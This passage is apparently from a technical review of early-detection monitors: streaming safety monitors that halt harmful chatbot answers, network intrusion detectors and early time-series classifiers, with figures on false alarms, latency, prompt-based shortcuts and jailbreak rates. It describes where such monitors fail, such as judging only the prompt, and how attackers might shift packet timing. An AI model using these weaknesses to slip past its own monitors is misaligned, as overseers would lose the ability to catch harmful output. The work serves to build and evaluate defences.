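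Across four benchmarks of sensitive but harmless requests, the second verdict cut the share of wrongly blocked answers from 28.7% to 7.2%, while the success rate of jailbreaks rose only from 12.0% to 12.5%. However, it also delays the stop, because the chatbot keeps writing while the second model reasons for up to 1,024 tokens. If that reasoning takes one second, a chatbot writing 50 tokens a second adds 50 harmful tokens before a correct alarm takes effect.

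### Judging the prompt instead of the answer

An alarm before the onset may be a forecast based on the answer, or the monitor may only have recognised a dangerous request. The request alone carries useful information. Mishra and colleagues trained five classifiers on prompts with their answers, then tested them with the answers removed. Four of the classifiers scored 0.38 to 0.51 in area under the precision–recall curve from the prompt alone, compared with 0.65 to 0.71 with the answer included. A random classifier would score about 0.04 on this data.

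A monitor that relies on the prompt will stop many safe answers, because chatbots refuse most harmful requests. In Mishra and colleagues' data, 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious, but only 3.7% of the answers were harmful. When the same four classifiers saw only the prompt, more than half of the exchanges they flagged were safe.

The 332 matched pairs that Lenin and colleagues used on HaloGuard give a more direct test, because a monitor can't tell the harmful answer in a pair from the safe one by judging the prompt they share. The results for HaloGuard after its first phase of training were:

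| Alarm raised on | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The harmful answer only | 13.9% |
| Both answers | 45.8% |
| Neither answer | 40.4% |
| The safe answer only | 0% |

Lenin and colleagues argue that the zero in the last row shows the monitor was judging the prompt, because a monitor that read the answers would sometimes get a pair backwards. That row is weak evidence by itself, because a perfect monitor would never get a pair backwards either. The two middle rows are more convincing. They cover the 86% of pairs where the monitor gave both answers the same verdict.

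This monitor typically raised its alarm 40 tokens before the onset, but its early alarms mostly didn't depend on how the answer would continue. When it flagged a harmful answer, it also flagged the safe answer to the same prompt 77% of the time. Someone who measured only timing could mistake these early alarms for good forecasting.

False alarms on the benchmarks showed the same problem. In a later, intermediate version of the monitor, 37.4% of false alarms came within the first three tokens. The average score at the first token was 0.59 for safe answers that the monitor went on to flag and 0.24 for those it didn't. One token reveals very little about an answer, so the difference must come mainly from the prompt.

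The likely cause is the first training set, in which 97.8% of the unsafe answers were harmful from their first token. With such data, a monitor can keep its loss low by making a prediction early and never revising it. Labels that switch at the onset of harm don't prevent this if the onset is almost always at the start.

Forecasting monitors could learn the same shortcut. Kavumba and colleagues sampled continuations only for unsafe prompts, because all the unsafe answers in their data came from such prompts. Every high target therefore belongs to an unsafe prompt, although the targets still vary within an answer. They tested for false alarms on XSTest, whose prompts only sound dangerous, so the results are weaker evidence about refusals and other safe answers to prompts that are dangerous. Matched pairs would test the monitor on those answers directly.

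### Corrective pairs and averaged weights

Lenin and colleagues tried to correct the shortcut with a second training set of 106,043 answers, about half of them unsafe. They sorted the monitor's mistakes into types, such as reacting to the prompt or to an innocent use of a word like "shoot", and generated new examples of each. They paired every safe answer with an unsafe answer to the same prompt, similar in vocabulary and length. About half of the unsafe answers begin with a harmless passage. The researchers generated that passage and the harmful continuation separately, so they know exactly where the harmful content begins.

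Two failed attempts show why safe and unsafe answers must be paired carefully. In the first, the team relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding unsafe counterparts. The false-alarm rate halved, but recall fell by 17 points, apparently because the monitor had learned to treat whole topics as safe. In the second, different language models wrote the safe and unsafe halves of each pair. Accuracy on the matched-pair test rose from 13.9% to 88%, but average F1 on the six public benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues think the monitor had partly learned to recognise each model's writing style. A high score on matched pairs can therefore be misleading if the test pairs were produced in the same way as the training data, as they were here.

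The final training set used the same model for both halves of each pair. Training on it taught the monitor to use the answer but worsened its overall performance. In one development round, average F1 was 72.8 for the original monitor and 69.1 for the corrected one. Retraining from scratch on both datasets gave 70.7. The corrected monitor's output scores had bunched together, so no single threshold separated safe from unsafe answers as well as before.

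The solution was to average the two monitors, weight by weight:

*θ*(released) = ½ *θ*(original) + ½ *θ*(corrected)

Each *θ* is the full set of a model's learned weights. Averaging them can work because the corrected monitor started as a copy of the original, so the two sets of weights are still similar. In the final round, averaging gave an F1 of 83.6, and false alarms on the benchmarks fell from 1,465 to 912.

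Averaging also brings back part of the shortcut. In another development round, Lenin and colleagues compared the equal average with the corrected monitor alone, using the same alarm rule for both:

| Version | Onset recall | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average | 47.6% | 81.0 |
| Corrected monitor alone | 72.6% | 76.3 |

Onset recall measures how well the monitor catches harm that begins partway through an answer. The researchers could have raised it by 25 points by accepting a 4.7-point drop in F1. They instead released the equal average, which does better on benchmarks that consist mostly of ordinary finished answers. They acknowledge that a service more concerned with catching harm early may prefer a version closer to the corrected monitor. That version seems better for long answers shown to the user immediately, if the operator can tolerate more errors elsewhere.

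### Alarms compared with human-marked onsets

*NExT-Guard* compares the alarm timing of two monitors trained on token labels, Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B and SCM-7B, with human judgement. The researchers chose 300 answers in which the unsafe passage was easy to locate. Annotators marked the tokens with explicitly harmful content, and the first marked token counted as the onset. Both monitors' alarms were far more concentrated near the beginning of the answers than the human-marked onsets were.

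The paper's own monitor followed the distribution of human-marked onsets more closely, although it uses no token labels. It starts with a full-context monitor and a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates a hidden state into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each feature *j*, the researchers take its highest activation in each of a set of safe and unsafe examples and compute

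*s*ⱼ = (mean in unsafe examples − mean in safe examples) ÷ (sum of the two standard deviations)

The monitor typically uses the 32 features with the highest *s*ⱼ. In live use, it computes a risk score at each token by summing those features' activations, each weighted by its *s*ⱼ, and stops the answer when the score crosses a threshold. Because the final labels serve only to choose features, the monitor is not trained to call a harmless opening unsafe.

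The paper attributes the signal to the full-context monitor's safety training, but much of the useful information may come from ordinary language modelling. The method worked about as well on Qwen3-8B, a general language model without that training, with F1 scores between 80 and 85. The new monitor averaged an F1 of 84.3 on three sets of answers, compared with 77.0 for Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, the best of the other streaming monitors. The whole lead comes from one set, SafeRLHF. On the other two, the new monitor averaged 82.1 and Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B averaged 83.7.

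The timing comparison also has limits. It plots how alarms and onsets are distributed over the length of the answers, so an early alarm on one answer can cancel out a late alarm on another. Annotators marked explicit harm, so even a sound forecast of harm would count as too early. That standard is reasonable for Qwen3Guard-Stream, because its training labels are meant to switch at the onset. Its early alarms suggest that it reacts to sensitive words or to the prompt, as the first-phase HaloGuard did.

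About half of SCM's early stops came within the first 10% of the answer, and given this result, some of them may have come before any harm. Others were probably justified, because 46% of the sentences in FineHarm's harmful answers are harmful and the harmful words are spread evenly through them. An average FineHarm answer has about 21 sentences, so the first 10% covers roughly two, and many answers will already contain something harmful by then. FineHarm has a label for every sentence, so comparing each stop with the first harmful sentence in the same answer would show how many of the early stops were premature.

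## Early detection of network intrusions

A text monitor usually receives the text itself, but an intrusion detector may receive either the network traffic or only a summary that another device produces afterwards. Waiting for the summary can add minutes to the detector's reaction time.

### Packets, flows and flow records

Each packet has a header, which holds addresses and delivery settings, and usually a payload, which holds the data. Most detectors group packets into flows by five header fields: the sender's and receiver's addresses, their port numbers (which identify the communicating programs) and the protocol. A flow record summarises one flow in figures such as its duration and the number of packets and bytes sent in each direction.

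According to *FlowTransformer* (Manocchio, Layeghy and colleagues, 2023), operators often work from flow records because capturing every packet on a large network takes too many resources and can expose private data. Most networks also already collect flow records, often through Cisco's NetFlow protocol.

A record can't include a flow's total duration or size until the flow ends. The device that writes the records typically sends one when the connection closes, has been silent for a set time, or has stayed open past a set limit, here called the reporting timeout.

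A connection to a company's server might stay open for ten minutes and carry a packet every half second. The tenth packet, which arrives 4.5 seconds after the first, might contain an attack on the server's software.

| What the detector receives | Wait after the tenth packet | Further packets delivered by then |
|---|---|---|
| One record when the connection closes | 595.5 s | 1,190 |
| A record every 120 seconds | 115.5 s | 230 |
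| A record every 10 seconds | 5.5 s | 10 |
| Each packet as it arrives | Computing time only | Usually none |

The summary also dilutes the evidence. If the tenth packet has 1,400 bytes and the others have 500, the average packet size is only 503.75 bytes in the 120-second record, compared with 545 bytes in the 10-second record. With 10-second records, however, the network has to handle 60 records for this connection instead of 5.

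Computing the summary takes time too. Panopoulos and colleagues ran CICFlowMeter, a standard tool that computes 77 statistics per flow, on a very small computer, the Raspberry Pi Zero 2 W. It took about 664 milliseconds for a 30-packet flow, while their own detector, A-THENA, classified the raw packets in 1.42 milliseconds. A leaner tool could be much faster, because a program can keep running totals and update an average or a standard deviation with each packet, so they overstate the problem when they call the 664 milliseconds an inherent limit of the approach. Such a tool would still have to wait for the flow to end unless it also reported its totals early.

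### Verdicts from the first few packets

Detectors generally become more accurate as more packets of a flow arrive. The detector in *NetNN* (2024) needed at least four packets to reach 90% accuracy and at least eight to exceed 95%, on a dataset of 1,000 flows. An earlier detector, in *Early Detection of Network Attacks Using Deep Learning* (2022), needed roughly one to three packets on replayed traffic and 0.04 milliseconds of computing per packet. At two packets a second, the eighth packet would arrive 3.5 seconds after the first, so waiting for packets would take thousands of times longer than processing them.

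A detector that always waits for eight packets will never classify a shorter flow. This matters because many attacks send only a few packets per flow, as *Early-Stage Anomaly Detection* (2024) found by comparing complete and partial flows. The detector in *A Flow is a Stream of Packets* (2024) avoids the problem by accepting any number of initial packets.

Some attacks also spread across many tiny flows. A scan that tries thousands of ports can leave mostly two-packet flows, none of which looks unusual alone. A-THENA counts the active flows. When there are more than five times the normal number, it groups packets by address and protocol and ignores the ports. If that doesn't reduce the number enough, it groups all traffic that uses the same protocol and goes to the same victim. Panopoulos and colleagues haven't tested this under the very heavy traffic where it would matter.

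### How A-THENA uses time

A-THENA is a transformer with only about 5,000 learned weights. It keeps up to 448 bytes of each packet and removes the network addresses so that it can't memorise the attackers' machines. After each packet, it estimates the probability of normal traffic and of each type of attack. It stops when one of these probabilities reaches 95%, or at the thirtieth packet.

Transformers have no built-in sense of order, so designers add a position code to each input. In the common sinusoidal version, the code for position *p* consists of pairs of numbers:

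sin(*p* ÷ 10000^(2*i*/*d*)) and cos(*p* ÷ 10000^(2*i*/*d*))

Here *d* is the length of the code (8 in A-THENA) and *i* counts the pairs from 0. A-THENA replaces *p* with *t*, the number of seconds since the flow's first packet. The next table shows the code's first number for the password-guessing attack and the normal traffic described at the beginning, which have gaps of 0.01 and 2 seconds respectively.

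| Code | Packet 1 | Packet 2 | Packet 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By position, either flow | 0 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| By time, password guessing | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| By time, normal traffic | 0 | 0.91 | −0.76 |

Position codes are identical for two flows even if one sends packets 200 times as fast as the other. Time codes let the model use the gaps between packets as evidence. In one recorded flood of web requests, the attacking machine paused for a long time between requests. The time-aware model gave most of its attention to the packets after the pauses, while the ordinary version spread its attention almost evenly over all 30 packets.

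Panopoulos and colleagues tested using timestamps in three kinds of positional encoding on three datasets of attacks on small connected devices. Accuracy rose in eight of the nine comparisons but fell from 79.4% to 69.2% in the ninth, so they choose the encoding for each dataset by its validation loss.

They also train on partial flows, made by cutting a flow after its first *k* packets, with most cuts near the beginning. The loss on a flow of *n* packets has the weight

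*w* = *e*^(−0.1*n*)

which is 0.90 for one packet and 0.05 for 30. A mistake on a single-packet flow therefore costs 18 times as much as the same mistake on a full one. Every partial flow keeps the label of the whole flow, so the training rewards an early verdict even when the attack itself comes later.

### Perfect accuracy after one packet

A-THENA classified every test flow correctly from its first packet on two of the three datasets, one of web attacks and one of attacks on MQTT, a messaging protocol for small devices. On the third, IoTID20, it was 93.8% accurate and needed up to 30 packets. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 98.9% accuracy on the MQTT data using statistics from CICFlowMeter, but it needed up to 30 packets to make a confident prediction.

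The first packet's timestamp is always zero, so timing can't have helped directly there. Panopoulos and colleagues argue that training with timestamps taught the model to interpret packets better, even when it later sees only one. That is possible, but the result also means the first packet's bytes were enough to distinguish, say, a database attack from a malicious file upload. The input still includes port numbers and other header settings, and the attacks are staged recordings, so the first packet may reveal which tool or recording session it came from.

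*Dynamic Temporal Positional Encodings for Early Intrusion Detection in IoT* (Panopoulos, Bartsioka and colleagues, 2025), the group's preliminary paper, gives a reason for caution. The researchers had only three recorded sessions for each type of web attack, and 18 flows in total. They trained models on different splits, each with six test flows, and kept the five best. Together, these five had an accuracy of 96.67% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, using at most four packets per decision. These percentages match 29 correct verdicts out of 30, with one false alarm on five normal flows. Choosing models by their test results would also inflate the accuracy.

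The later paper has about 2,240 web flows from the same public dataset, probably because it divides the recordings into smaller flows. Panopoulos and colleagues held out 10% of the flows for testing and don't mention keeping flows from one session together. If flows from the same session were in both the training and test sets, the model could have scored well by recognising the session.

IoTID20 is more informative because the detector can't reliably classify its traffic from the first packet. With a confidence threshold of 60% or lower, A-THENA decided within 15 packets but was only about 88.9% accurate. Raising the threshold to 95% increased accuracy by about five percentage points but doubled the longest wait.

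Attackers can also manipulate the timing of their packets. A-THENA's training stretches and compresses the gaps between packets by up to 50%, but Panopoulos and colleagues haven't tested it against attackers who change their timing deliberately. An attacker guessing passwords could copy the two-second gaps of normal traffic. Sending 1,000 packets would then take 33 minutes instead of 10 seconds, so the detector would have slowed the attack even if it failed to recognise it.

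### Recurrent, convolutional and transformer detectors

Panopoulos and colleagues also compared A-THENA with four earlier detectors that use packet order but not time. Each of the four classified a flow once its confidence reached 95%. The packet counts below are the highest among correctly classified flows, and the computing times are for 30 packets on the Raspberry Pi.

| Detector | Web attacks: packets, false alarms | MQTT: packets, false alarms | Computing time |
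|---|---|---|---|
| eRNN (recurrent) | 17, 19.1% | 6, 18.4% | 20.1 ms |
| eTransformer | 30, 0% | 3, 11.1% | 35.8 ms |
| eAtt (convolutional) | 3, 19.1% | 1, 19.1% | 1.4 ms |
| eGlo (convolutional) | 2, 28.6% | 1, 33.4% | 0.6 ms |

The two convolutional networks, which apply the same small learned filters along the whole sequence, decided soonest, but eGlo wrongly flagged about three in ten normal flows. A 95% confidence score from one network may be far less reliable than the same score from another, so the table doesn't show which architecture would be fastest at an equal false-alarm rate.

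Fard, Komarov and Wunder (2026), in *Cross-Layer Intrusion Detection in 5G O-RAN*, come closer to that comparison and measure delay in seconds. They used a public dataset of attacks and normal use, recorded on a 5G test network at University College Dublin. They summarised its radio measurements, such as signal quality and error rates, in 10-second windows. The three sequence models received the eight latest windows. Fard and colleagues set each model's threshold to flag 1% of normal windows in the training data.

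The convolutional model caught 79.2% of attack runs in the first 10-second window and all of them within 60 seconds. The recurrent model, a GRU, caught only 75.3% at any point, and a transformer caught 68.8%. Yet the three models had almost the same AUROC, at 0.945, 0.936 and 0.925 respectively. Logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of one window's statistics, had a higher AUROC and caught about 96% of runs, so a model doesn't need a memory of earlier windows to do well here.

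Fard and colleagues conclude that whether a score crosses the threshold at all matters more than how quickly it crosses. The percentages are consistent with 77 test cases, which come from repeated splits of just 42 recordings. Each split had only one normal run for testing, too few to measure how often a whole normal run sets off an alarm. Some of the convolutional model's advantage could come from flagging more data in general, whether normal or not.

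Some attacks remained hard for every model to detect. When classifying traffic by type, the detectors labeled between 27% and 46% of denial-of-service windows as normal, whatever the architecture or input. One such attack, Slowloris, ties up a web server by opening connections and sending incomplete requests as slowly as possible. Over ten seconds, its statistics resemble those of a quiet network. Shortening the windows to five seconds barely helped, because the summary statistics still discard the order of events within each window.

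### How long a time slot should be

Window length also affects detectors that examine a whole network at once. *Time Series Based Network Intrusion Detection using MTF-Aided Transformer* (Joshi and Gurusamy, 2025) divides traffic into time slots. For each link, the system sorts traffic levels into ranges and calculates how often traffic moves from one range to another. A transformer then classifies these patterns together with a map of which machines were communicating.

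The researchers varied the time slot from 1 to 20 times the duration of the shortest flow. Precision fell at both extremes, especially when slots were too long. A short slot contains too little data to show a pattern, while a long one violates the model's assumption that the network's connections stay the same throughout the slot. Results were stable between 4 and 7 times the shortest flow's duration, and they chose 5.

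The preferred slot length depends on the traffic. If the shortest flow lasts 0.2 seconds, the slot lasts one second and ends, on average, half a second after an attack that begins at a random moment. The model's computing time is 8 milliseconds. Joshi and Gurusamy report detection that is 50.76% faster than the alternatives, but this figure matches the difference in average computing time and leaves out the wait for the slot to end. They chose the slot length by precision alone, without measuring how many attacks each length caught or how soon.

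### Attention over sequences of flow records

A detector that uses flow records can look for patterns across several of them, such as a long series of failed logins. *FlowTransformer* is a toolkit for building transformers that do this. Manocchio and colleagues used it to compare causal attention, in which each record can draw only on earlier ones, with attention in both directions. Causal attention suits live traffic, where the detector has to decide whether the newest flow is part of a suspicious sequence.

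The causal design did not consistently reduce accuracy. Among two-layer models, the causal versions scored 0.8 to 2.7 F1 points lower than the bidirectional ones on three datasets. Among twelve-layer models, the causal GPT design beat the bidirectional BERT design by 1.1 to 3.4 points. The two-layer models did about as well as the twelve-layer ones and were much faster. On one dataset, a two-layer model processed about 8,500 flows a second, compared with 834 for GPT and 277 for BERT.

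How the model combined its hidden states mattered far more. A two-layer model that classified the newest flow from that flow's own hidden state had an F1 of about 0.97 and a false-alarm rate as low as 0.14%. Averaging the hidden states of the whole sequence instead gave an F1 of at most 0.35 and a false-alarm rate of at least 17%. The average mixes in earlier flows that may be unrelated to the newest one, even though attention has already added any relevant information from them to the newest flow's hidden state.

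Moczkodan and Ragab (2026), in *Do Transformers Actually Help Intrusion Detection?*, tested nine models on CIC-IDS2017, a widely used dataset of recorded network traffic. The sequence models received up to 20 flow records from the same conversation. About 73% of the sequences had fewer than 20 real records, and earlier researchers often filled the remaining positions with copies of the last record. The transformer relied on these copies. When Moczkodan and Ragab filled the positions with zeros and masked them so that the model ignored them, the transformer's macro F1 fell from 0.78 to 0.53, while an LSTM's fell only from 0.78 to 0.76.

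The transformer performed best on sequences with 20 real records, with a macro F1 of 0.89. But it did badly on short histories, which are all a detector has when it must react early. The LSTM was also faster, taking 0.13 milliseconds per sequence compared with 1.73 for the transformer.

All of these sequence models still have to wait for the record itself. In the ten-minute connection above, if the reporting timeout were 120 seconds, causal attention over records would begin 115.5 seconds after the attack. But using several records can reveal attacks that no single flow shows. El Mahdaouy, Oualil and Ait Yahia (2026), in *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, note that evidence of a real intrusion may be spread over many flows and machines and over minutes to days, yet many detectors still judge each record alone. They find that the benefit of added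 context depends heavily on realistic data and on tests that never let the model use later traffic.

Such tests are difficult to build from existing recordings. Moczkodan and Ragab tried training on the first 80% of CIC-IDS2017 and testing on the rest. The dataset's creators had staged different attacks on different days, so only two of the 13 traffic classes appeared in the test portion. Every model did little better than one that always predicts the most common class.

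### False alarms multiplied by traffic

Networks carry so many flows that a tiny false-alarm rate can produce an unmanageable number of alarms. Imagine a network with 10 million flows a day, 100 of them attacks, and a detector that catches all 100. The share of alarms that are real is

attacks caught ÷ (attacks caught + normal flows × false-alarm rate)

The next table applies this to the false-alarm rates that Moczkodan and Ragab measured. The stricter test removed repeated records and used only conversations absent from training.

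| Detector and test | False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, ordinary test | 0.04% | 4,000 | 2.4% |
| Random forest, stricter test | 0.14% | 14,000 | 0.7% |
| Transformer, stricter test | 2.7% | 270,000 | 0.04% |

For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.001%, or one normal flow in 100,000. A-THENA had a perfect record on the MQTT data, but the test set had only 602 normal flows, far too few to show a rate that low. Zero false alarms among 602 flows is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5% (at 95% confidence), or 50,000 false alarms a day on this network.

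These alarms also delay the response. If an analyst spends one minute on each, the random forest's 14,000 false alarms take 233 hours of work a day, and a real alarm raised within milliseconds could wait a long time in the queue. Automatically blocking flagged flows would remove the queue but cut off 14,000 legitimate connections a day. Analysts can group alarms with the same cause, so the actual workload may be smaller.

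### Lessons for text and agents

Reviewing an agent's log only after the session ends causes the same kind of delay as waiting for a complete flow record. Checking each action as it happens removes that delay. The base-rate calculation also applies, since a chat service that gives 10 million harmless answers a day would wrongly stop 14,000 of them at a false-alarm rate of 0.14%.

Packet timing is probably less useful. The gaps between a chatbot's tokens depend mostly on the hardware and its load, so they are weak evidence of whether the text is harmful. The gaps between an agent's actions depend largely on how long its tools take to respond, although a sudden burst of deletions or downloads could still be a useful warning.

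Packet counts aren't comparable to token counts either. A-THENA reads 448 bytes from one packet, which could hold roughly 110 tokens of English text, so a verdict after one packet may be based on far more evidence than a verdict after one token.

Network researchers could label the packet where an attack begins, as some agent benchmarks label the first harmful step. A-THENA's datasets label only whole flows, so an alarm at packet 1 counts as a perfect early detection even if the attack arrives in packet 10.

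## Early exit, early decisions and cascades

An intrusion detector that classifies a flow from its first packets spends less time waiting for input. A monitor can also save computing time by doing less work on the same input. In the running example, the full-context monitor waits 7.98 seconds for the answer to end and then computes for 0.1 seconds. Halving the computation would raise the alarm 0.05 seconds earlier, while deciding at token 230 instead of token 600 would raise it 7.4 seconds earlier. Computing time matters more for a slow monitor like Diff-DAgger, which takes 776 milliseconds per evaluation.

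### Leaving a network early

An early-exit network has small classifiers attached to some intermediate layers as well as the last one. At the first exit, the classifier computes a probability for each label. If the highest probability reaches a threshold such as 0.95, the network returns that label and skips the remaining layers. Otherwise the input continues to the next exit. Teerapittayanon and colleagues introduced early-exit networks in 2016. Wei and colleagues list later methods that vary how many layers a language model uses, including Depth-Adaptive Transformer (2020) and Confident Adaptive Language Modeling (2022).

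Suppose a monitor has 24 layers, takes 20 milliseconds to run them all, and has exits at layers 8, 16 and 24. If 70% of inputs leave at the first exit, 20% at the second and 10% at the last, the average input uses

0.7 × 8 + 0.2 × 16 + 0.1 × 24 = 11.2 layers

which takes about 9.3 milliseconds. But the last 10% still take 20 milliseconds, and well-disguised harmful requests are likely to be among them. The saving can also disappear when a graphics processor handles many inputs together. In a batch of 64, at least one input will almost certainly need all 24 layers, so a system that returns the whole batch at once gains almost nothing.

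In token-by-token monitors, early exit also leaves the key-value cache incomplete. If token 50 exits at layer 8, layers 9 to 24 have no stored keys and values for it. When a later token goes past layer 8, the system has to compute the missing keys and values or approximate them.

An early "harmful" verdict shortens the reaction latency, while an early "harmless" verdict only saves computation and risks missing harm that the deeper layers would have detected. The two verdicts therefore don't need the same threshold.

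Cunningham and colleagues measured how much worse a probe performs when it uses fewer layers. A probe using all of the chatbot's layers missed about 1.4% of the attacks in their test set. It missed more when it used only every second or every fourth layer. Because these probes still used layers from throughout the chatbot, the test doesn't show how much worse a probe would perform if it exited halfway through.

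### When to stop waiting

Researchers on early classification study how to decide before the whole input has arrived. Renault, Bondu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Classification of Time Series*, describe it as a stopping problem. Measurements arrive one at a time, and the system has to choose when to stop and give a single verdict. A verdict *ŷ* at time *t*, when the true label is *y*, costs

*C*ₘ(*ŷ* | *y*) + *C*_d(*t*)

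The first term penalizes a wrong label and the second penalizes delay. At each step, the system estimates the total penalty for deciding now and for deciding at each later step. It waits only if the estimated penalty is lower at a later step.

Suppose a monitor has to block or clear a connection after one, two or three packets. Clearing an attack carries a loss of 10, and blocking a normal connection carries a loss of 4. After the first packet, the probability of an attack is 0.4. The expected loss is 0.4 × 10 = 4 for clearing and 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 for blocking, so the best immediate decision is to block.

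In the training data, the second packet moves the probability to 0.85 in 40% of such cases and to 0.1 in the other 60%. Blocking at 0.85 has an expected loss of 0.6 and clearing at 0.1 has an expected loss of 1, so the average is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.84. The third packet always shows which decision is correct.

| Decide after | Expected cost of error | Cost of waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
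| Packet 1 | 2.40 | 0 | 2.40 |
| Packet 2 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.84 |
| Packet 3 | 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

The monitor waits for the second packet and then repeats the comparison. If the probability is 0.85, blocking carries a total penalty of 1.6, less than the 2.5 for waiting again, so the monitor blocks. If the probability is 0.1, it clears the connection, with a total penalty of 2. If the probability is still 0.5, as it might be for an unusual connection, blocking carries a penalty of 3, so the monitor waits for the third packet. If the penalties for waiting were higher, at 2 for the second packet and 6 for the third, the monitor would block after the first.

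A plain confidence threshold of 0.8 leads to the same decisions in the original example, because the more likely label has a probability of 0.6 after one packet and 0.85 or 0.9 after two. This helps explain the benchmark results of Renault and colleagues, who compared published stopping rules using the same classifier. On 77 datasets, with equal penalties for both kinds of error and a delay penalty that rose steadily, a plain threshold was among the four best methods and performed about as well as Economy, which forecasts future penalties much as in the example.

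Many of the more elaborate methods did poorly. Two trivial rules, always deciding at the first step and always waiting for the end, outperformed most methods at seven of the ten tested trade-offs between error and delay.

The second set of tests resembles safety monitoring more closely. The penalty for missing an anomaly was 100 times that for a false alarm, and the penalty for delay grew exponentially. Economy was now the best method overall, and the plain threshold fell out of the top group. Renault and colleagues explain that the threshold still did well because the delay penalty became large only after about 60% of the sequence, and by then the classifier had usually crossed the threshold. A threshold might do worse where most of the damage comes early.

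These methods also need probabilities that match real frequencies, so that about 80% of the cases scored at 0.8 belong to the predicted class. Removing the step that corrects the probabilities slightly reduced the threshold method's accuracy, but it sharply reduced the performance of Calimera, another method that forecasts costs.

The stopping problem ends with one final verdict, but a safety monitor usually can't clear an answer before the answer is complete, so it chooses between raising an alarm and continuing to watch. Delay matters little when the answer is harmless, unless the service is holding the text back. Renault and colleagues note that in many applications the penalty for delay depends on the true label, a case their benchmark doesn't cover.

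### Harmless events with the same beginning

Wu, Der and Keogh (2021) argue in *When is Early Classification of Time Series Meaningful?* that good benchmark results may be a poor guide to live performance. Their main example is a system that listens for the spoken words "cat" and "dog". The first sounds are enough to tell the words apart in a test set that contains only those two, but in ordinary speech the same sounds also begin "cattle", "catalogue" and "dogmatic". If the system acts on the first sounds, most of its alarms may be false, and it can't wait for the rest of the word without giving up early classification.

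They identify two related problems. A pattern may contain a smaller part that is common by itself, as "lightweight" contains "light". Unrelated events may also look alike to the sensor, just as "flour" sounds like "flower". To test the effect on live data, they placed recordings of people aiming a gun or pointing a finger between long stretches of random data. The early classifier TEASER raised thousands of false alarms for every correct one.

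As with network alarms, a ratio like this can arise because real events are rare, even if the classifier works correctly. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of attacks and normal connections gives a connection a 0.85 probability of being an attack. The evidence is about 5.7 times as likely for an attack as for a normal connection. If only one real connection in 10,000 is an attack, the same evidence implies an attack probability of about 0.06%, or roughly 1,800 false alarms for each real one.

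Wu and colleagues also found a flaw in the test data. Many datasets had been rescaled so that each complete sequence had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This rescaling requires the whole sequence, so the rescaled opening values contain information about the future. When they shifted each test recording slightly up or down, about as much as tilting the camera by two degrees would, the accuracy of six early classifiers fell from 87–95% to 59–71%.

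Even when a monitor does decide early, the time saved may be too short to be useful. One heart-monitoring paper reported reaching a decision after 64% of a heartbeat. A heartbeat in that data lasts about half a second, so Wu and colleagues calculate that a doctor would learn of the problem 0.18 seconds sooner.

Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues (2021) replied in *Early Classification of Time Series is Meaningful* that a trained system will learn that "cat" is ambiguous if its training data includes "cattle" and "catalogue", and will wait for more sound before deciding. In their view, the heartbeat example shows only that delay does little harm in that application. Half an hour can be critical when an operator has to start a power station before a peak in demand. They concede that rescaling casts doubt on some published accuracy figures, but point out that many methods don't need it, and recommend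 dropping the rescaled datasets from benchmarks.

The first part of the reply is correct in principle. In the connection example, a monitor that used the true probability of 0.06% would clear the connection instead of blocking it. But this requires training data with enough harmless look-alikes, and probabilities that reflect how rare attacks are. Achenchabe and colleagues don't test a system on a long stream, so their argument doesn't refute the finding of thousands of false alarms.

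Three of them later worked on the benchmark by Renault and colleagues, which partly addresses the criticism of the data. It adds 34 datasets without the rescaling, and the ranking of the methods hardly changes. But every sequence still has a known beginning and end, and Renault and colleagues chose the new datasets partly because accuracy on them improves as more data arrives. They leave continuous streams to future work.

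For text monitors, the questions in XSTest that only sound dangerous are the equivalent of "cattle".

### Adapting depth and time together

ADTGuard, the monitor that Wei and colleagues published in October 2026, varies which of the chatbot's layers it uses for each token. It also carries a memory from one token to the next. It works as follows:

1. Before the answer begins, it averages the prompt's hidden states over all layers and condenses them into a summary.
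2. For each new token, a small attention module combines this summary with the basic representations of the answer's tokens so far, taken from before the first layer. The result is a list of numbers, *c*ₜ.
3. It scores every layer *ℓ* by comparing *c*ₜ with a learned key *k*_ℓ, and chooses the four layers with the highest scores.
4. A recurrent network goes through the token's hidden states at those four layers, from shallowest to deepest, and summarises them.
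5. A second recurrent network updates the memory with a weighted average of the four hidden states and computes a risk score. If the score exceeds 0.5, the service withholds the token and ends the answer.

The score for each layer is

*e*ₜ,_ℓ = (*W c*ₜ) · *k*_ℓ ÷ √*d*

where *W* is a table of learned weights and *d* is the length of the key. A softmax over the four chosen scores gives the weights for the average.

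In the last step, the summary of the four layers changes how quickly the memory updates, much as the update gate does in DeepContext. In a simplified version where the memory is a single number, it keeps a fraction *e*^(−Δ) of its old value at each token, where Δ is the step size. That fraction is 99% when Δ is 0.01 and 14% when Δ is 2.

ADTGuard selects which layers' results to use, but it doesn't exit early, because the chatbot, Qwen3-8B, runs all 36 of its layers anyway to write the next token. In a record of ADTGuard's selections during training, layers 20 to 22 made up 73% of the total, so much of the useful information may be available well before the last layer. An exit after layer 22 would still need its own test, because ADTGuard can also use deeper layers when needed.

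Wei and colleagues had only one label per answer, so ADTGuard derives its own token targets during training. In the first pass through the data, every token in a harmful answer has the target 1. After each pass, the method looks at where the monitor's score rose. It divides each rise by the total of all the rises and adds them up from the start of the answer, which gives a curve *c* from 0 to 1. The next target is

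*β* + (1 − *β*) × *c*

where *β* falls from 1 to 0 over the five passes. Suppose a four-token answer scored 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8. The rises are 0.2 and 0.6, so *c* is 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 1. With *β* at 0.5, the targets are 0.5, 0.625, 0.625 and 1. With *β* at 0, they equal *c*. The opening is no longer labelled harmful merely because the answer ends badly, although a mistaken early rise in the score can also find its way into the targets.

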